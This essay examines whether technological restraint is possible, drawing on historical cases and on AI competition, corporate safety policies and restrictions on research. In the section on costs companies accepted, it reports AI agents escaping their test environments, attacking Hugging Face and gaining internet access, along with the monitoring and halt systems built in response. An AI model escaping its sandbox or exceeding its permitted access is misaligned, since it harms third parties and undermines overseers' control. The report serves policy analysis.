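In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Less than a year later, a Council of Europe treaty against human cloning opened for signature. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States has no federal ban. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never let independent scientists test the claim. Nobody has verified the birth of a human clone.

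Part of the reason is that cloning was difficult and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 reconstructed embryos. But the technique improved, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned macaques. Companies now clone pets for tens of thousands of dollars. A reckless clinic could probably have attempted a human clone by now, though the attempt would have led to many miscarriages and perhaps badly ill children.

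The United States restricted supersonic flight after it was already in use. A supersonic aircraft makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react, and about a quarter of those surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The Anglo-French Concorde still crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003. But it burned so much fuel that supersonic travel might have remained a luxury even without the ban.

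President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban in June 2025. Earlier that year, a test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic had broken the sound barrier without an audible boom reaching the ground. On June 30, 2026, the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, as Maharishi (2026) reported in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. Trump's order calls for final noise standards by mid-2027, according to Daleo (2026) in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*. NASA is also testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump", as Rowe (2026) notes in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*. If the rule takes effect, airlines will be able to fly at supersonic speeds over land, but more than fifty years late and with quieter aircraft. Someone applying the strong inevitability claim to aviation would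 not have predicted either the delay or the change of design.

Mirror life does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Natural proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections and spread through ecosystems with little to stop them. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed the danger was not real, and asked funders not to support such work.

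Some of the scientists who issued the warning had been trying to create mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. Those who issued the warning thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so two years of restraint are little evidence that it will last.

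### Substitutes and slow payoffs

The Mechanize founders argue that restraint works only when people have a substitute for the technology or would have to wait a long time for its benefit. The table shows how useful each case is as a test of that claim.

| Case | Who restrained whom | Substitute | Time to payoff | Visibility of violations | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Scientists and campaigners restrained researchers and governments | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost | Cooling within a year or two of large-scale spraying, but most savings decades away | High for spraying on a global scale, low for a few balloons | No deployment since the first proposal in 1974; taboo on papers until 2006 |
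| Nuclear power | Voters, governments and regulators restrained power companies | Coal, gas, hydroelectric, wind and solar power | Often a decade to build a plant | Very high | Italy since 1987; US largely since the late 1970s |
| Challenge trials | Ethics boards restrained researchers and drug companies | Ordinary trials, slower by months | Months | High, because regulators must see the results | Partial since 1974 |
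| Reproductive cloning | Governments and scientists restrained clinics | Fertility treatment and donors, but not for a genetic copy | About nine months for parents, decades for a state | Low, because a clone looks like any other baby | Since 1997 |
| Supersonic flight over US land | The FAA restrained airlines and manufacturers | Ordinary jets, about half as fast | As soon as flights begin | Very high, because people hear the boom | Since 1973; repeal under way |
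| Mirror bacteria | Scientists restrained themselves and colleagues | Mirror molecules made by chemists | A decade or more | Low, because the work needs only a laboratory | Since 2024 |

Nuclear power and mirror bacteria fit the objection best. A country without reactors can burn gas, and chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine without creating a living cell. Supersonic flight fits too, since ordinary jets reach the same airports a few hours later.

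Challenge trials fit less well, because the benefits would have come within months and ordinary trials were a poor substitute when each month of the pandemic cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars. Human cloning would also quickly benefit parents who wanted a genetic copy of themselves or of a dead child, and they have no substitute. But few people want such a copy enough to pay for it and risk having a sick child.

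Geoengineering is the hardest case for the objection. Nothing else would cool the planet as fast or as cheaply. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur particles cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius within roughly a year. The restraint still fits the objection, because most of the climate damage lies decades ahead and governments lose little by waiting a few more years. It will no longer fit if they keep waiting once the damage reaches trillions of dollars a year.

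So none of the six cases clearly refutes the objection, but this is partly because the objection doesn't specify what counts as a substitute. If any inferior alternative counts, nearly every technology has a substitute, including transformative AI, since human workers can do the same jobs more slowly. If only an equally good alternative counts, people have resisted several technologies that had no substitute. The Mechanize founders need to say how much worse the alternative can be before restraint fails.

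In these cases, the people who held back did not become vulnerable to those who went ahead, and that may matter more for AI. France's reactors did not give it a way to coerce Italy. A government that expects superintelligence to give a rival military dominance has a much stronger reason to build it than Italians had to build reactors. Weapons treaties are a closer test of whether governments will hold back when a rival could gain that kind of advantage. Geoengineering may become another, because states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from it, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026).

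Scientists also held back in fields where violations are hard to detect, such as human cloning and mirror-cell research. They had reputations to lose, and few of them wanted to do the work anyway. The people who defied these norms mostly did so in public, because they wanted customers or attention. Make Sunsets sells its credits on a website, and Clonaid held a press conference. This is some evidence against the claim that a ban would only drive work underground, though a clone successfully kept secret would not appear in the historical record.

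### Forgotten technologies

AI Impacts studied three cases closely. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys dozens more in much less detail. Some of the delays he lists had nothing to do with caution. Weavers worked for about 5,000 years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors stayed away from mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

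In other cases people did worry about the danger or about their treaty commitments. The United States decided against nuclear-powered cruise missiles, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are delayed or given up. People know about the weapons that states built, but the ones states turned down are mentioned only briefly, if anyone recorded them at all. People who do come across an abandoned project tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas thinks this makes them too pessimistic about restraint in general, but he is not very hopeful about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and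 produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features weaker or absent in AI.

Selection can also bias the evidence in the other direction. AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so it was likely to find some. Maas's list includes projects such as nuclear-powered aircraft, where cost mattered as well as risk, and abandoning a project that was too expensive is weak evidence that people can resist a profitable technology. Restraint can also look permanent until it ends. In 2020, someone compiling a list like this could have described the supersonic ban as a 47-year success with no end in sight.

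Germans closed working reactors at a cost of billions of dollars a year, and that case alone disproves the claim that people always use a technology that pays. But the six cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many technologies were equally tempting. People resisted half of them if there were 12, but only 1% if there were 600. Neither the Mechanize founders nor their critics have counted them.

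The cases are better evidence about delay than about permanent abandonment. Restraint on nuclear power, cloning and supersonic flight lasted for decades, which counts against the strong inevitability claim as a general law of technology. The cases don't refute the weak claim, since the supersonic ban is being lifted and geoengineers are raising money.

Superintelligence may also need stricter restraint than any of these technologies did, because a single system might cause a global disaster. American opponents of nuclear power could count it as a victory that builders completed so few reactors in four decades, but AI Impacts points out that this level of success would not be enough for superintelligence.

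## How competition steers AI companies today

Nobody who gave up reactors or human cloning faced commercial pressure like that on today's AI developers. These developers talk openly about the pressure, so their conduct is more direct evidence about competition than any historical comparison.

### AI in December 2026

AI agents now carry out long software tasks by themselves. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, made large gains in science, programming and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though their safeguards were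 off and nobody was defending the network.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

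AI companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents. This adds to the competitive pressure, because a company that falls behind on one model may develop the next one more slowly. A lead is therefore worth more than it was when people did all the research.

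### Why companies spend more than they earn

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares.

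Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total leaves out $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, the stated commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue grew 47% that quarter. If it kept growing that fast for another year, it would reach about $320 billion a year, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue.

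OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. It therefore spent about $2.80 for every dollar of revenue.

Expected profit might explain spending on this scale, which present profit can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. An investor who gave the company a 10% chance of winning 5% of that market would expect $150 billion of revenue, enough to justify large losses now. According to Quartz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap".

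Rivalry, rather than expected profit, is probably the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI are spending so quickly. A monopolist with the same profit expectations could build its data centres slowly, wait for better chips and keep its prices high. Anthropic instead paid extra for computing it needed immediately, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Both companies are in a price war with Chinese competitors, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

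Investors can also lose patience. A slowdown in OpenAI's quarterly growth to 18% in the second quarter unnerved them. Outside investors fund much of the race, so a law that convinced them the largest markets would stay closed could reduce spending well before anyone inspected a data centre.

### Founders who expected AI anyway

Neither leading company started because it had found a profitable product. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

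OpenAI could not pay for the computing it wanted with donations, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' returns. In September 2024, Davis and Robison (2024) relayed a report that Altman had told employees to expect a move away from nonprofit control. Former employees and others objected, and state attorneys general scrutinised the plan. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap on returns but left the nonprofit formally in control. Competition for capital had changed the organisation a great deal, though outside pressure preserved part of the original design.

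Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," he says in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic planned to show that a company could build AI carefully, so that others would copy its methods. He admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

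Altman's email shows how the belief that powerful AI was inevitable helped start the race to build it. He expected somebody to build it, so he helped found a laboratory to do so. He may still have been right, since Google was already working on AI and might have built it alone. But OpenAI and then Anthropic added to the number of leading developers. Under the earlier formula for independent developers, if each has a 2% chance per year of going ahead, the chance that nobody has built the technology after ten years falls from 82% with one developer to 55% with three.

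### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its safety rules and sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development too. In April 2025 it added an exception that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

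OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival that prompted the change. This keeps it from becoming the least careful developer, but if a reckless rival removed nearly all its safeguards, OpenAI could loosen its own considerably and still keep the promise. The only real limit is the requirement about overall risk, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise from the original 2023 version to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company promised instead to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

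These are the clearest cases of companies naming rivals as the reason for weaker promises. That might not be the real reason, because a company that wanted more revenue would also prefer to blame its competitors. Either way, Anthropic thought in 2023 that it could keep the promise, and by 2026, when it had far more revenue to lose, it no longer did.

### Releases brought forward

Competition has changed release dates too. Google hurried to announce its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. After an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A few weeks later Anthropic, which was raising money at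 a valuation of more than $60 billion, was rushing to finish Claude 3.7 Sonnet while its rivals hurried out their own models.

Companies in a hurry to launch a model can shorten its safety testing. In 2024, OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* that they had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

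Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to test it further and partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI set off that race anyway when it released ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic may have given up a large commercial advantage by waiting. This is the best example of the assumption behind the strong inevitability claim, that when one developer holds back, a rival soon takes its place.

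### Costs that companies accepted

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 many AI developers agreed that they might soon need to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down unilaterally.

The cause was an accident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run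 was still on hold. Security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

OpenAI did this while trailing Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was already more than 50% higher, as Semafor reported the following day. Anthropic said it did not itself need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring.

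The pause shows that a company can stop some of its work while a rival continues. It is less clear that OpenAI acted for the public's sake, because it had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and more escapes could have brought lawsuits and new laws. California did sue OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI released Astra only about two weeks after announcing the pause.

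In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These precautions affect how OpenAI builds its models, but the company resumed work after eleven days.

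Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a different kind of sacrifice when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model was still much better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33%. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and nobody can recall a downloaded model or reliably stop users from removing its safeguards. Most customers would hardly notice the loss, and in December the model led those that anyone can download.

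Restraint sometimes attracts customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute helped drive a surge in use that briefly made Claude the top app in the American App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Kahn also found that Anthropic's reputation for safety was helping it win business customers. But the Pentagon quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI, so the military still had a supplier.

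Amodei says that competition for staff works the same way. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but this is a plausible way for competition to spread precautions, at least ones that are easy to adopt. It would do less for a precaution that delayed progress by months, because a company that adopted it might no longer be able to offer researchers the best models to work on.

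### Why developers ask for limits

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their central request, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They wanted a future pause to be possible but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a pause.

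OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more direct in early September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as intended) and monitoring (catching it when it doesn't) well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He added that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research (Kahn, 2026).

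Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and that the four biggest laboratories backed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

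In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. The government could block dangerous training or releases, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If a developer normally takes six months to build each model, a 90-day wait with no other development would stretch this to nine months, and it would complete four generations instead of six in three years. Developers would probably do useful work during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

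A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely ask for such a law and still race until it passes. VandeHei and Allen (2026) accept roughly this explanation in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, written after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. They conclude that the developers do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic is using fear of AI to get rules that would protect it from competitors. He had already made this charge in August, according to Fortune (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Compliance costs burden a small company more than one with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, and a universal waiting period would tend to preserve the leader's advantage.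 Many AI safety bills exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that this spares them.

Regulatory capture poorly explains OpenAI's support. OpenAI has lower revenue and larger losses than Anthropic, so a rule that locked in the companies' current ranking would hurt it. OpenAI might still welcome protection from smaller entrants, and a rule can help large companies while also protecting the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but asks why anyone should let the industry police itself when regulation could change those incentives.

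The companies have given up little by asking for regulation. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reports that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the September call, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November proposals. The companies' voluntary actions are better evidence of how serious they are. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has promised to develop industry standards with or without government support. But by November, Anthropic was also selling a new leading model, Claude Fable 5.2.

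None of these executives is asking for a ban like the one Sanders and Casar have proposed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he expects great benefits from it. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His position fits the weak inevitability claim but not the strong one, since he thinks rules could change when transformative AI arrives and how dangerous it is.

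### From capability to transformation

Even if no one could slow the AI race, the race alone would not determine when transformative AI arrives, because the term refers to AI's effects on the economy and society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on those abilities. A hospital may have a system that diagnoses illness better than its doctors and still need years to change its procedures, staff training and the rules on who is liable for mistakes.

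Kapoor and his coauthors also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. A computer can verify a mathematical proof within minutes, but a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was good. If they are right, legislators and courts can greatly influence when transformation happens, even if they have no influence over research. Kapoor's group wants governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

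Kapoor and his coauthors' argument is weaker where AI developers don't depend on other institutions. OpenAI does not need hospitals or courts to change before its agents can help train the next model. Kapoor and his coauthors take this possibility seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. A superintelligent system that escaped its developers' control could also do harm long before most businesses adopted it, so slow adoption offers much less protection against that danger than against sudden unemployment.

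### Delays of weeks and delays of years

Companies' voluntary pauses have lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI's came after something had gone wrong. A company can pause for two weeks without losing many customers, but not for a year when rivals release new models every few months. No leading developer has tried a pause that long. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would almost certainly need a rule that also bound his competitors.

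Governments have already held back more than one developer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The delays were short and affected finished models rather than training. But officials imposed limits on two rivals within months of each other, and both complied.

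The people running AI companies are also an unrepresentative group. Those who thought the technology too dangerous to build mostly didn't start companies to build it, while Altman had decided before OpenAI existed that someone would build it. The conduct of people like him is good evidence of how hard it is to leave a race after joining it, but much weaker evidence of what voters, legislators and courts could make them do.

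## What happened to research that governments restricted

Over the past sixty years, governments have restricted several fields of research. A funding limit withdraws one source of money but leaves the work legal, while a criminal ban makes the work an offence, whoever pays for it. Licences, export controls and voluntary pauses fall somewhere in between. These restrictions put very different pressure on a scientist who wants to carry on, though all of them can look like precedents for a ban on AI research.

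### Stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining the cells required destroying embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep renewing themselves in the laboratory. Only 21 lines were eligible, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*. Scientists could still create new lines with state or private money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded work.

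To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared the field with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. It also dates from 1998, and no policy restricted it. They took 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted later papers that cited them. Without the statistical adjustments, their measure is roughly

R = (US stem cell papers / foreign stem cell papers) ÷ (US RNA interference papers / foreign RNA interference papers)

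In 2002 and 2003, American follow-on work was 59% lower than expected. About 41 American papers appeared for every 100 expected from the record of RNA interference, so R was about 0.41. The shortfall shrank to 29% over 2004–2007, and in 2007 itself there was no clear gap.

R can fall because Americans do less research or because foreigners do more, so a fall in R doesn't show whether research stopped or moved. The decline began in 2001, too early for the August announcement to explain all of it. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged some scientists.

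After 2003, researchers at the top 25 American universities returned almost to the expected level, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues in 2001, but the number held up after that. Scientists with rich donors or foreign partners got around the limit openly.

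Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field until 2010 and found no significant overall loss. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of RNA interference research. State governments had replaced some of the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. The policy had a clearer effect on the creation of new cell lines, which was the work it targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of that work declined while countries with looser rules did more of it.

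Legal limits seem to have mattered much more than the funding limit. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where laws or strong social norms constrained the research. These countries produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, about 60% less than their share of other stem cell papers would suggest. Part of that gap may reflect public opinion, because a country that passes such a law probably has fewer scientists who want to do the work.

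Some of the missing research moved to countries with flexible rules, which had 54% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 43% of papers on other stem cells. Oliver Brüstle, a leading German researcher, told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that he thought about leaving every day. Neither study found signs of secret laboratories, though counts of published papers would be unlikely to reveal them.

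The restrictions also made a substitute more valuable. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto showed how to turn mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 it did the same with human skin cells. Yamanaka might have done this without the restrictions, but the ethical objection to using embryos was one of his reasons for trying.

### Psychedelic drugs

Psychedelic research came much closer to stopping everywhere. By the mid-1960s psychiatrists had published more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD, covering about 40,000 patients. In 1970 the United States put the drug in Schedule I, its most restrictive legal category, and a 1971 United Nations treaty committed its members to similar controls. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a systematic review of how people feel in the days and weeks after taking these drugs, found seven eligible papers from 1958–1971,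 none from 1972–1998 and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. The review had narrow criteria, and a little other research continued between 1972 and 1998.

The law still allowed research under licence, but getting a licence was slow and expensive. In 2013 only three British hospitals held the licence required to keep Schedule 1 drugs, and obtaining it took about a year. One American company charged roughly $12,000 for a gram of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. British scientists found heroin easier to study than psilocybin, because doctors could already prescribe heroin.

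Scholars dispute how much of the decline the law caused. Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, points out that the United States never prohibited LSD research. The manufacturer, Sandoz, withdrew its sponsorship in April 1966, and the number of research programmes fell from 70 to nine, four years before Schedule I existed. Federal agencies then kept some of the research going. Oram's *Efficacy and enlightenment* (2014) gives equal weight to researchers' difficulty in proving that the treatment worked after a 1962 law required controlled trials. Hall (2021), in *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, adds that later trials were disappointing and that drug companies had little interest in paying for more.

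Scheduling therefore explains the long lull in psychedelic research better than it explains the initial collapse. Angell (2026) reports in *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* that a US federal health agency now says Schedule I status hampered studies for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also changed its attitude, and says in *Psychedelic Drugs* (2026) that it supports the development of psychedelic treatments.

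People kept taking psychedelics after governments restricted them. *Over 30 million psychedelic users in the United States* (Krebs, Johansen and colleagues, 2013) estimated that about 32 million Americans alive in 2010 had tried one. The rate was highest, at 20%, among people aged 30 to 34, all of whom were born after the United States put LSD in Schedule I. Probably nearly all recreational use continued underground, but almost no published research did.

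A drug user needs only a seller, but a clinical researcher needs a legal supplier, an ethics committee, a funder and a journal, and any of them can refuse. A few therapists, such as Leo Zeff in California, treated patients in secret, but their sessions could not serve as the controlled trials that regulators require. Illegal markets did reward chemists for designing synthetic substitutes for cannabis to get around the law, and many of these were more potent than cannabis itself.

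### Recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules binding on its grantees in 1976.

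This pause was easy to keep because it lasted only seven months, covered a small part of the field, and was requested by scientists who were among those most likely to do the experiments. The rules that followed lasted longer and met more resistance. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, hurrying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work within the rules, but the breach did not become public for months.

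The next year Walter Gilbert's Harvard group, which wanted to clone the human insulin gene, took its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because the rules required extreme containment. The experiment failed. Genentech, a young company, succeeded first, using genes that its collaborators had built chemically, which the rules treated more leniently. Scientists responded to the same rules by breaking them, moving abroad and redesigning the experiment, and redesigning worked best.

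American officials paused some research again after two laboratories made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, roughly half of which the NIH allowed to resume before the pause ended in December 2017. It also affected one of the ferret laboratories, in Rotterdam, which depended on American money.

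Nobody seems to have measured how much of this work continued elsewhere. A later case shows one way around a rule that depends on funding. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the original Covid-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant, and the combined virus killed eight out of ten infected mice. They had not asked the NIH to review the experiment, and the university said they didn't need to because it had paid for the work itself.

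President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. His order also ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight, and called for a plan to govern work that receives no federal money. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for a replacement policy, which left scientists unsure which experiments the order covered.

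### Edited embryos

The clearest example of restricted research done in secret is the work of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. Chinese guidelines forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. He forged an ethics approval, recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and edited a gene in their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

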